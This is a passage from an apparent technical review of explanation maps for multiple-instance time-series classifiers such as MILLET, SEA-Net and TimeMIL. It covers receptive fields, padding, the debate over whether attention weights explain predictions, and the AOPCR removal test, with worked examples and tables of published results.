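In the four-block model, each embedding's receptive field spans 667 of the 1,008 time points, which is large for what Rehman and Mondal call a local region of the series. Their description is wrong for the six-block version, which they also trained. Its field extends 1,037 time points in each direction, so every embedding can depend on every measurement. The four-block model's field extends 333 time points each way, so the same is true when the series has 300 time points, the median length in the 85 UCR datasets.

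Whether a long receptive field is a drawback depends on the task. In an ECG with 100 measurements a second, FCN's field lasts 0.14 seconds. At 60 beats a minute, beats are one second apart, so no FCN embedding can compare two intervals between beats. InceptionTime's field lasts 2.35 seconds and can hold three beats and so the two intervals between them. But the embedding that detects an irregular interval may be centred on the quiet stretch between two beats, and the map would then highlight a place where the trace looks normal.

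If a highlighted stretch is L time points long and the network's receptive field is R, the measurements that could have produced it lie within a range of L + R − 1 time points. For a highlight of 50 time points, this range is 63 time points with FCN, 284 with InceptionTime and 716 with the four-block SEA-Net. Drawing the range as a bracket under the map would show the user how precisely the highlight can locate those measurements.

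The receptive field is an upper limit, and a trained network may make little use of its outer parts. In WebTraffic's Spikes class, the pattern consists of changes at scattered single time points. Early and colleagues report that InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling highlights the regions surrounding these spikes, so the highlighting is wider than the spikes but stays near them. Users can measure the spread in their own model by changing the value at one time point, running the model again and noting which contributions change.

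The formula does not account for standardisation, which makes the contribution of each time point depend on the whole series. Rehman and Mondal subtract the mean of each series from its measurements and divide the result by the standard deviation of the series. If an artefact doubles the standard deviation of an ECG, every heartbeat in the recording becomes half as tall before it enters the network. The artefact can therefore change the contributions of distant time points whose receptive fields do not contain it.

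### Layers that mix the whole series

TimeMIL's self-attention layers can relate time points at any distance, which Chen and colleagues present as an advantage. This affects how to read the map, because the vector at time point 800 may contain evidence from time point 50. The weight that the class token gives time point 800 in the second layer may therefore reflect an event at time point 50.

The first layer is easier to interpret because its input vectors come from a convolutional backbone and the wavelet filters and have not yet passed through self-attention. This is a reason to plot the two layers separately, although the first layer's weights alone do not describe how the model reaches its final output.

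Chen and colleagues show attention maps for a synthetic dataset and two real ones, StandWalkJump and AtrialFibrillation, and judge that the maps locate the patterns of interest accurately. So self-attention does not necessarily shift the highlighting away from the relevant pattern, but the architecture does not guarantee that they line up, and each new model needs its own check.

Rehman and Mondal rejected self-attention for SEA-Net partly because it removes the bounded receptive field that they think the interpretation relies on. Their own gated (mean) encoder also removes it. This variant averages the embeddings over the whole series, uses the average to compute a weight for each of the 64 embedding dimensions, and rescales every embedding with those weights, so a change anywhere in the recording can alter all the contributions. It was their most accurate small model on WebTraffic, at 0.955,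 but a team that chooses it for accuracy loses the bounded receptive field.

### Padding and position

A filter centred near the start of a series needs measurements from before the recording began. The original versions of FCN, ResNet and InceptionTime fill in these missing values with zeros. Early and colleagues found that this biased their models towards the start and end of the series, because the zeros created a false signal. If a recording ends at a value of 2, for example, the zeros add a sudden drop from 2 to 0.

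Padding can affect embeddings well inside the series. In a network whose filters move one time point at a time, R − 1 embeddings, divided between the two ends of the series, have some padding in their receptive field. Of the 1,008 embeddings in a WebTraffic series, that is 13 with FCN, 234 with InceptionTime and 666 with the four-block SEA-Net.

MILLET instead repeats the first and last measurements, which reduced the bias. This adds an artificial flat stretch, which could cause trouble when flatness is a sign of a class, and Early and colleagues note that some problems may need different padding. When a map is dark at the ends, a user can test for a padding effect by cutting the recording at a different place and checking whether the dark region moves with the cut.

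A network can also use padding to locate a pattern. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues generated series of weak noise and inserted a pattern covering 10% of the length, with only its position differing between the two classes. Although average pooling discards time order, networks with larger receptive fields separated the classes better, and average pooling was no obstacle once the field covered the whole series. The padded ends probably made this possible. A filter responds to a pattern the same way everywhere except where padding enters its field, so an embedding that covers both the pattern and one end can encode the distance between them. Such an embedding may be centred on the noise in between, and a map would then highlight that noise.

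The position encodings in MILLET and SEA-Net can also change a map because they add the term w(c) · pⱼ to each class score. Suppose the same wave occurs twice in a recording and w(c) · zⱼ is 0.3 both times. If the position term is 0.5 at the first occurrence and −0.5 at the second, and b(c) is 0, the scores are 0.8 and −0.2. The map then shows the first wave as support for the class and the second as evidence against it, although the signal is identical. The attention weights may also differ, making one wave darker than the other.

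This may be correct behaviour. If every recording starts at midnight, a burst of electricity use at time point 100 can mean something different from the same burst at time point 600. If recordings start at arbitrary times, position has no meaning, and the model has learned a coincidence in the training set. Averaging the maps of many recordings helps to separate the effect of the signal from the effect of its position. Patterns that occur at varying times blur out, leaving a profile that the model applies to all recordings.

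### Classes defined by absence

Series in WebTraffic's None class contain no inserted pattern, so a map for this class has no correct place to highlight. Ordinary traffic fills these series, but also most of each series in the other nine classes, so no single stretch shows that a series belongs to None. This class therefore does not fit TimeMIL's rule that one positive time point decides the class.

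A model can predict None without any positive evidence. Suppose its logit is −0.2 and the logits of the other nine classes are all −3. The probability of None is then 65%, even though every time point in its map may count slightly against it. To understand this prediction, a user has to look at the maps of the other classes and see that none of those classes has support.

With top-k pooling and κ at 0.1, the logit for None is the average of the 101 highest contributions in a WebTraffic series. A series with a pattern may still have 101 embeddings that look entirely ordinary, and then the pattern does not lower the logit for None. The model can still predict the right class, but only by giving it a higher logit.

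Other absences occur at specific times. In atrial fibrillation the P wave is missing before each beat, and an embedding whose receptive field covers both the gap and the following beat can respond to the combination. The map may then highlight the gap, where there is no P wave to see, or the beat, which may look normal. A cardiologist could easily dismiss either highlight as an error.

### What signs and shades leave out

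A positive contribution raises the logit of its class, but the class's probability depends on how that logit compares with the others. If a time point contributes 2 to class A and 3 to class B, it appears as support in both maps but moves the prediction towards B. Adding the same amount to every class's contribution at a time point would change the colours in all the maps without changing any probability. A map of the difference, eⱼ(A) − eⱼ(B), is more useful for explaining why the model gave A a higher probability than B.

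Shading can hide how large the contributions are. If the software scales each map to its own largest value, a recording whose contributions peak at 0.2 looks the same as one whose contributions peak at 20. A fixed scale solves this for recordings processed by the same model, but not across models, because logits have no natural unit. When Rehman and Mondal plotted SEA-Net beside MILLET, they had to express changes as fractions of each model's original logit.

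Readers also notice a small dark area more than a large pale one. Ten dark time points that contribute 5 each add 50 to the sum used to compute the logit, while 400 pale ones that contribute 0.25 each add 100. The pale stretch contributes twice as much, but most readers would pick the dark one as more important. Printing the total contribution of each highlighted stretch next to the map would prevent this mistake.

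### Spikes in a washing machine's recording

The UCR dataset LargeKitchenAppliances contains recordings, each 720 time points long, of electricity use by washing machines, tumble dryers and dishwashers. Early and colleagues concluded from MILLET's maps that the model had learned a different pattern for each appliance: long periods just above zero for washing machines, spikes above five for tumble dryers, and prolonged use just below five for dishwashers. Their example of a washing machine recording also contains short spikes above five, which the map shows as evidence against "Washing Machine".

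The negative colour shows that the embeddings at the spikes lowered the model's logit for "Washing Machine" in this recording. It describes the model's response rather than the appliance's behaviour, since the recording comes from a washing machine and such machines can evidently produce these spikes.

It is less certain which property of the spikes mattered. It could be their height, their short duration, the sudden rise, or the level of use around them. If the backbone was InceptionTime, each embedding can depend on 235 time points, a third of the recording. The map for one class also doesn't show that the spikes favoured "Tumble Dryer", because they may have lowered all three logits. Checking this requires the maps for the other two classes.

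The threshold of five is not in watts, because Early and colleagues used standardised data. If each series was standardised separately, as is usual, five means five standard deviations above the average of that recording. The same burst of power would then have a lower standardised value in a recording where the appliance draws a lot of power at other times. Standardisation also means that at most about 30 of the 720 time points can lie close to five, so even the "prolonged" use of the dishwasher is short compared with InceptionTime's receptive field.

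Early and colleagues' three signs are therefore good hypotheses about the model. Someone could test the tumble dryer sign by collecting every spike above five in the test set and checking how often these spikes raise the "Tumble Dryer" logit relative to the other two logits.

### The edges of a cut-off

In WebTraffic's Cutoff class, traffic falls almost to zero for 36 to 288 time points. InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling mainly highlights the start and end of this period and leaves much of the middle pale. Early and colleagues read this as insight into how the model decides.

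The model may be detecting the sudden drop and the sudden return, since these abrupt edges would identify a cut-off. A low level alone would not be enough, because ordinary WebTraffic series have a low point every morning and the Trough class contains a smooth dip.

The map is also consistent with the model depending on the low stretch between the edges. An embedding at the start of the cut-off can depend on more than 100 time points after it, so its contribution may come from the drop, from the flat period that follows, or from the contrast between them. The measurements in the pale middle may still matter, because they lie within the receptive fields of the coloured embeddings, and changing them could change the colour at the edges.

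The embeddings in the middle can register the edges, so an inability to detect them doesn't explain why the middle is pale either. In a cut-off of 200 time points, the central embedding is about 100 time points from each edge, within InceptionTime's receptive field. Training could have produced a model with its evidence in the middle, but it happened to produce a different arrangement.

Two edited recordings would help to show whether the edges or the low middle decides the Cutoff score. The first would keep both edges but fill the middle with ordinary traffic. The second would keep the low middle but make the changes at its ends gradual. If the score stayed high only in the first, the edges would probably be the deciding feature.

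A reader who only wants to find the cut-off can use the map as it is, because the two marks enclose it. But the marks are easy to mistake for two separate events, especially when the cut-off is long.

### Peaks that the model found but did not predict

The same model did worst on WebTraffic's Peak class, in which part of the series contains a smooth bump. Its accuracy there was 0.76, compared with 0.86 to 1.0 for the other nine classes. It misclassified 12 of the 50 Peak test series, most of them as None. Early and colleagues found that the maps for some of these 12 showed support for Peak in the right place.

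In those cases the network had detected the bump, since the embeddings there raised the logit for Peak. The error arose when the model combined the contributions and compared the classes. Suppose, for example, that the bump covers 60 of the 1,008 time points.

| | At the 60 time points of the bump | At the other 948 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4 each | −0.1 each | 0.14 |
| None | −1 each | 0.3 each | 0.22 |

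Both maps correctly show that the bump supports Peak and counts against None. The model still predicts None because the ordinary traffic outweighs the bump in the average. If top-k pooling averaged the 101 highest of these same contributions, the logit for Peak would be 2.3 and the logit for None 0.3. A model trained with top-k pooling would learn different values, so this does not prove that it would have detected the missed peaks, but changing the pooling head might correct the dilution.

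The miss in another published example doesn't fit this explanation. The inserted bump hardly changes the series and sits near an existing peak. In this case the signal itself may be too weak, and a different pooling head might not help.

Positive colour at the inserted bump would be partly a coincidence if the Peak map gave the same colour to ordinary peaks. WebTraffic series rise every evening, so each contains about seven such peaks. Comparing the colour at the bump with the colour at evening peaks in None series would show whether the model distinguished inserted bumps from natural peaks.

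Early and colleagues suggest that this kind of analysis would be useful for models in production, where the true class is unknown. If the model predicts None, a user who opens only the map for the predicted class would see the evidence for None. To find a missed peak, the user would also need the maps for the competing classes, at least those with the next-highest logits.

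## Whether attention weights can be read as reasons

A contribution map shows whether each embedding raised or lowered a class score. TimeMIL and the attention-pooling version of MILLET instead display attention weights, which show only how much each time point counted in the pooling. People often take a large weight to mean that the model chose the class because of that part of the series. Researchers working on text began to dispute that reading in 2019, and researchers in pathology have since joined the debate. The main experiments used words or patches of tissue rather than time points, so their relevance here depends on how closely the networks tested resemble MILLET and TimeMIL.

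### Agreement, shuffling and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights explain a prediction only if they agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and if different weights would lead to a different prediction.

Most of their networks used a BiLSTM, an encoder that processes a text in both directions and gives each word an embedding that can depend on all the other words. A soft-max attention layer averaged these embeddings, and a final layer classified the average. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries.

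To test the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used how much the output changed when the word was deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At a τ of 0.4, the rankings order about 70% of word pairs the same way. The table gives the average τ for texts in the positive class.

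| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, word-by-word encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Agreement is much higher with the word-by-word encoder, which computes each embedding from a single word. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the lower agreement, because the attention weights apply to embeddings that mix many words, while the heatmap shows them on single words. The same mismatch arises when software colours one measurement with the weight of an embedding that covers 235 measurements.

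Low agreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work that found little correlation among a range of importance measures. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, however, gradients and deletion mostly agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

For the second condition, they kept the embeddings, shuffled only the weights of each text 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the network gave the word "waste" a heavy weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling also changed the output little for many other texts with a few heavy weights.

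They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by at most 0.01. In the same review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction essentially the same. For many texts, the new weights were almost as different from the originals as the measure allows. Summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words there nearly determine the diagnosis, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

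Attention weights can have no effect on the class score. If the encoder has spread the evidence so evenly that every embedding gives the class a score of 2, any weights that sum to 1 produce a weighted average of 2. The attention map may still show one dark word and many pale ones.

### Removing the embeddings with the heaviest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights at least rank the embeddings correctly by importance, regardless of how the embeddings relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the final layer. Their networks classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes per task.

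In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing the embedding with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but often not by much. Some of the networks weighted sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, and removing the sentence with the highest weight left the predicted class unchanged in more than 80% of documents. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to reveal the topic. An ECG with the same abnormality at every beat could produce the same result.

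They next removed embeddings one at a time, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

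The product has a simple meaning in MILLET's attention pooling. The logit there is a weighted sum, so its gradient with respect to one weight is

∂logit(c) / ∂aⱼ = w(c) · zⱼ / t

Multiplying the gradient of the logit with respect to aⱼ by aⱼ gives the signed amount that time point j adds to the logit. Serrano and Smith used the gradient of a probability, which also depends on how the embedding affects the scores of competing classes. Apart from this difference, the ranking that worked best in many of their tests is a contribution map. Their result is therefore evidence for plotting contributions instead of weights, even when the network has an attention layer.

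The encoder's reach also mattered. With recurrent encoders, the predicted class often changed only after a large share of the embeddings had been removed, even in texts of several hundred words. It changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder that reached two words to each side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention order also worked about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many embeddings.

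### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention weights agree poorly with gradients but disputed what the adversarial weights prove. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce them. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false. An IMDb review averages 179 words, and a two-class network reduces them to a single number. Many different weightings will therefore give the same result.

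They proposed their own tests on two-class tasks. In one, they trained the network with equal weights for all words. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped these datasets.

Another test used the trained LSTM network's attention weights in a simpler network, which processes each word separately and learns only how to score it. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network. The table shows F1 scores.

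| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
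| Word-by-word, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on all four datasets, more than the weights the simpler network learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention captures something about word importance that doesn't depend on one model.

That conclusion is more about the words and the task than about the LSTM's decision. Weights that help a different network probably mark informative words, which is closer to localisation than to faithfulness, because the LSTM could still have based its prediction on other words. The weights may also give the other network some information about the LSTM's prediction, since the LSTM computes them after processing the whole text and could distribute them differently for the two classes.

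The adversarial weights in the last row come from a complete network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. For each text, the training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more value on having different weights. This adversary has to compute its weights for every text with one set of parameters. It proved harder to push far from the original than Jain and Wallace's separate searches had suggested, but it was possible. On IMDb, an adversary with an F1 score of 0.905 had weights that differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Its predictions differed by an average of only 0.022.

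Two working networks can give nearly the same answers with very different attention maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the attention weights cautious. Each map may still be accurate for its own network, since the two networks may compute the same answer in different ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that changing only the random starting values of training can change the attention weights.

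*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the trained adversary to question answering and sentence inference, where it did not produce different attention weights. Attention may be less interchangeable in those tasks, or the adversary's search may have been too weak. Chaszczewicz also reports a later argument that attention explains more in some language tasks than in the classification tasks at the centre of the dispute.

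### Weights that cannot show opposition

None of these tests checks whether a heavily weighted item supports or opposes the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that a faithful explanation has to give the direction of an item's effect as well as its size.

Their test takes the item with the largest explanation score, ignoring the sign, and removes it or replaces it with a neutral item. If x* is that item and ŷ is the predicted class, the change in confidence is

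ΔC = (probability of ŷ with x*) − (probability of ŷ without x*)

ΔC is positive when the item supported the prediction and negative when the item opposed it. The test counts a violation when the explanation score and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so every top-weighted item that opposed the prediction is a violation.

The table gives the share of violations for reviews (Yelp), news articles (AGNews) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

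| Explanation score | Yelp | AGNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient, without its sign | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On the image questions, the region with the largest attention weight was evidence against the answer in 40% of cases. Multiplying the attention weights by the full gradient nearly eliminated these cases.

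Liu and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the gradient's sign, but their figures suggest that its size matters just as much. Multiplying the attention weight by the size of the gradient always gives a positive value, so the result can't show that an item counts against the prediction. It still has fewer violations than raw attention, probably because it picks out a more influential item. A heavily weighted embedding with a score near zero has little effect on the prediction.

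An attention weight does not show whether a stretch of the time series counted for or against a class, so an attention map is misleading only if it is read as showing support. A reader who takes a dark stretch to mean "this counted, for or against" is not misled. But a doctor who sees a single dark heartbeat next to a diagnosis will naturally take it as support for that diagnosis. In a washing machine recording, MILLET found spikes that counted against the class "Washing Machine", and a map of that recording that showed only weights would invite the same mistake.

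Liu and colleagues also found that four common measures of faithfulness hardly differed between explanations with many violations and those with few. These measures cover many items at once, which can hide an error about the most prominent one. So a good overall score for an attention map doesn't show how the most heavily weighted stretch of the series affected the prediction.

### From words to bags

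In pathology, a digital tissue slide can contain thousands of small patches, which form a bag with one diagnosis. Some attention-based networks for these slides pass the weighted sum to a classifier with non-linear layers, so a patch's weight is no longer simply related to its effect on the output.

Suppose a bag has two patches whose embeddings are both 5, with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Their weighted values, 4 and 1, add up to 5. If the classifier outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't, the score is 1. Setting either patch's weighted value to zero reduces the score to 0. The score therefore depends completely on both patches, but the attention map makes the first look four times as important as the second. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* that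 patches with low attention can still contribute substantially because of the non-linear steps.

Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, avoid the problem by classifying each weighted patch first and adding the resulting scores:

usual order: score = f(Σ aⱼzⱼ)

additive order: score = Σ f(aⱼzⱼ)

In the second formula, each patch has its own term, and the terms add up exactly to the score even if f is non-linear, so users can read off every patch's contribution. Javed and colleagues report that accuracy stays similar. However, the classifier can no longer respond to a combination of patches. In the example, both terms would be zero, so the additive network would have to learn another way to detect the pair.

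The argument about non-linear layers doesn't apply to MILLET's attention pooling, because its classifier is linear. TimeMIL is more vulnerable to it, because the output of its first attention layer passes through a second layer before reaching the classifier.

### Instances that depend on one another

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, question the assumption that an instance has a fixed meaning. They define an instance's evidence by its effect on its bag's label. A good explanation should then meet three requirements: an instance's score can depend on the rest of the bag (context sensitivity), the score has a sign (positive and negative evidence), and higher scores go with stronger evidence (ordering).

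Bags of handwritten digits show what each requirement means. Suppose a bag is positive if it contains both a 3 and a 4. The 3 matters in the bag {3, 4, 7} but not in {3, 1, 7}. In the attention design of Ilse and colleagues, the raw score r of each digit depends only on that digit, and the soft-max makes the ratio of two weights

a₃ / a₇ = exp(r₃ − r₇)

Nothing else in the bag appears in this ratio. If the 3 has twice the weight of the 7 in the first bag, it also has twice the weight in the second. In an attention map of this kind, the 3's rank relative to the other instances already there can't depend on whether a 4 is present.

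If a bag is positive when it has more 4s than 5s, each 4 supports the positive class and each 5 opposes it. A network has to take both digits into account, so it may give both heavy weights, and an attention map could show them in the same colour. A sign is needed to tell them apart. The map could also fail the ordering requirement, by giving a 4 that hardly affects the result a darker shade than one that decides it.

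Hense and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation to obtain scores that can meet these requirements. The method distributes the network's output backwards through the layers to the instances. The resulting scores can be positive or negative and depend on what the network computed for that bag. They tested the method on three toy settings and four real histopathology datasets, and report better explanations than existing methods. When two instances matter only together, the method still needs rules for dividing the credit between them, and different rules can give different maps.

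Even a signed map doesn't show how pieces of evidence combine. If both the 3 and the 4 have positive scores, a reader can't tell whether the network needs both or either is enough. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to heatmaps in general. Its method instead measures how well a network's behaviour matches readable rules about tissue features.

The problem in the digit example is less severe for time series, because a MILLET attention weight can reflect an unusually short interval between two heartbeats if both fall within one receptive field. Only beats further apart are like the separate digits, and TimeMIL's self-attention can relate those too.

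### Attention heatmaps in pathology

Heatmaps are common in this field, but Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, say that researchers have barely investigated their validity. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They recommend attention overlays for a first check of whether a model's attention falls on relevant tissue or on pen marks and folds, but they count attention only as evidence of association. They say researchers should change a region and measure how the output changes before claiming that the region influenced it. They also advise using at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, and reporting where the two disagree.

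In *Do Foundation Models See Biology?*, Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues (2026) tested attention maps against measured gene activity instead of a pathologist's judgment. They trained attention-based networks to predict genetic changes in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, from tissue images. They then used 18 tissue samples in which a separate technique had measured gene activity at about 69,000 known spots. In each sample, they compared the 10% of spots that received the most attention with the 10% that received the least.

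High-attention spots had more activity in groups of cancer-related genes. The average difference was 0.329 standard deviations for the broadest groups and 0.055 for individual genes. If the values follow a bell curve, a random high-attention spot would exceed a random low-attention spot about 59% of the time for the broadest groups and 52% for individual genes. The weights therefore contain some biological information, but a spot's weight is a poor guide to the activity of any one gene.

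ResNet50, an older image network, produced the smoothest attention maps, with large connected areas of high attention, but they matched the biology less well than those of newer networks. Its difference for the broad gene groups was 0.161, compared with an average of 0.363 for five newer networks trained on pathology images. A smooth, continuous highlight in an ECG could be just as misleading, since the smoothness may come from the backbone's wide receptive field.

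Srikanthan and colleagues examined where the attention fell, but did not test whether the predictions depended on the high-attention spots. They acknowledge that the gene activity may be linked to the predicted alterations only through shared features of the tissue. Some of their networks predicted little better than chance, so a match between those networks' attention maps and biology would not mean that the maps highlighted useful evidence.

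### What a weight does establish

Attention is part of the classifier's computation, unlike a picture drawn afterwards. In MILLET's attention pooling, an embedding with a weight of zero adds nothing to the logit, whatever it contains. If all class scores in the series are between -10 and 10, a time point with a weight of 0.01 can change the sum used to compute the logit by at most 0.1.

Pale areas, where attention weights are low, are therefore more informative than dark ones in this kind of head. An embedding with a weight near zero can't contribute much unless its class score is extreme, whereas one with a high weight may contribute a lot or a little. The measurement at the same time step as a low-weight embedding may still contribute a lot, because it can also enter neighbouring embeddings that have high weights.

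Attention also often finds the right instances, such as the nines in Ilse and colleagues' digit bags. In Sun and colleagues' pathology model, an attention layer selects patches, and a second part of the network makes the final prediction from those patches alone. On two datasets of cancer slides, 87.1% and 85.3% of the top 20 patches lay inside the tumour. The selected patches in this model have to contain enough evidence for the prediction. Ordinary attention lets every patch contribute, so the heavily weighted patches need not contain enough evidence on their own.

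Early and colleagues conclude that MILLET lets users understand a model without "expensive (and often ineffective) post-hoc explainability methods". The claim is more plausible for the contribution maps of instance and conjunctive pooling than for attention weights alone, which did poorly in the researchers' own removal tests. Other researchers try to improve the weights during training, for example with *Counterfactual Attention Regularization*, the method named in the title of *CAR-MIL* (2026).

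### Which findings carry over to time series

The objections that follow from the formulas apply directly to MILLET. Its attention weights have no sign, as in a text network, and very different weights can produce identical predictions. A WebTraffic series has 1,008 time points, and the model computes ten logits, each a weighted sum. Keeping all ten logits fixed imposes ten equations on 1,008 weights, so the weights can move in at least 998 independent directions without changing any prediction. An adversarial search for different weights that preserve the prediction on a single series would therefore succeed almost automatically, at least for small changes, and would reveal little about the trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to such searches is stronger here than for film reviews.

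Their equal-weights test is more useful, and MILLET's results already include a version of it. Instance pooling is conjunctive pooling with every attention weight set to 1, and with ResNet and InceptionTime it was almost as accurate on the UCR datasets. Attention therefore adds little accuracy on average with these backbones. It is more likely to matter on Chen and colleagues' datasets with several variables, where conjunctive pooling had a clearer lead over average pooling.

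These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they show whether a task needs attention but not whether a particular model depends on its attention weights. To test that, a user can replace a trained model's attention weights for a series with their average and rerun the pooling step. If the class scores hardly change, the differences in weight shown by the highlighting had little effect on the prediction.

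The violation rates of 28% to 40% come from particular text and image networks, so they are only suggestive for ECGs, where the rate could be much lower or higher. The rate is easy to measure in MILLET. For each test series, the user finds the time point with the highest attention weight and checks whether its embedding favours the predicted class over the runner-up. The share of series that fail this check is the time-series counterpart of the violation rate, measured at the level of embeddings.

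TimeMIL has no such shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that violations for weight multiplied by gradient were 14 percentage points higher in transformers, which rely on self-attention as TimeMIL does, than in simpler attention networks. They also found more violations as they added non-linear layers to text networks. A gradient may therefore help recover the direction of TimeMIL's evidence, but less reliably than in a network with one attention layer and a linear classifier.

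## Testing reliance by removing time points

A reader can test a map by changing the highlighted stretches of a recording and running the model again. If the class score depends on those stretches, it should fall more than when the reader changes other stretches of the same length.

The test comes from image classification, and Rehman and Mondal trace its usual score to a 2017 paper on images by Samek and colleagues. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues published *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* in 2020. Early and colleagues cite it for a rescaling step that improves maps of data with several variables. In 2023, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues proposed quantitative measures for time-series classifiers because explanation methods gave different results on the same task and the existing ways of comparing them had drawbacks.

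Early and colleagues test MILLET's maps with a score called AOPCR, short for "area over the perturbation curve to random".

### The AOPCR procedure

For one series and one class c, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the whole series and record the logit of c.
2. Rank the time points by their value in the map, highest first.
3. Remove the top 5% of time points and record the new logit. Remove the next 5%, and continue until half the series is gone.
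4. Subtract each of the ten new logits from the original one and average the ten falls.
5. Do the same for three random orderings and subtract their mean result.

If F(X) is the logit for the whole series and F(X₋ₖ) is the logit after the removal of k blocks, then

AOPC(ordering) = Σ [F(X) − F(X₋ₖ)] / 10, for k = 1 to 10

AOPCR = AOPC(map's ordering) − mean AOPC of three random orderings

The full version of the formula removes one time point at a time until only one is left. Early and colleagues remove blocks instead to save computation. Counting the random orderings and the original series, the test runs the model 41 times per series.

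A positive AOPCR means the map finds influential time points better than chance, and a negative one means it does worse. Many published values are far above 1, so the score must measure drops in logits, because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

The highest-ranked time points count most in the average, because the first block is missing from all ten measurements and the tenth from only one. Time points in the lower half of the ranking are never removed, so AOPCR does not test whether stretches that the map shows as evidence against the class really oppose it. Removing time points in reverse order would test this.

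The blocks can also be too coarse. A series in WebTraffic's Spikes class has about ten spikes and the first block contains 50 time points, so a map that ranks the spikes first to tenth gets the same score as one that ranks them 41st to 50th.

### The four-point example again

In the earlier example for conjunctive pooling, four time points had contributions of −0.9, 2.0, 0.2 and 0, which averaged to a logit of 0.325. Suppose we remove one time point at a time, keep the other contributions fixed, and average them.

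| Ordering | Logit after 1 removal | After 2 | After 3 | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution (2, 3, 4, 1) | −0.23 | −0.45 | −0.90 | 0.85 |
| By attention weight (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Random, on average | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Ordering by attention does badly because it removes time point 1 first. Removing that point raises the logit, and the later decreases barely offset the rise.

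The random result of 0 is an average over all 24 possible orderings. A single ordering can give a result anywhere from −0.95 to 0.85, so three random orderings are a noisy baseline for one short series. The noise matters less when results are averaged over hundreds of long series.

How the experimenter removes a time point also affects the result. If the experimenter sets each removed contribution to zero and still divides by four, a random ordering lowers the logit by 0.16 on average. After subtracting this baseline, ordering by contribution scores 0.37 and ordering by attention scores −0.04. The attention ordering has gone from slightly better than chance to slightly worse, although the model and both rankings have not changed.

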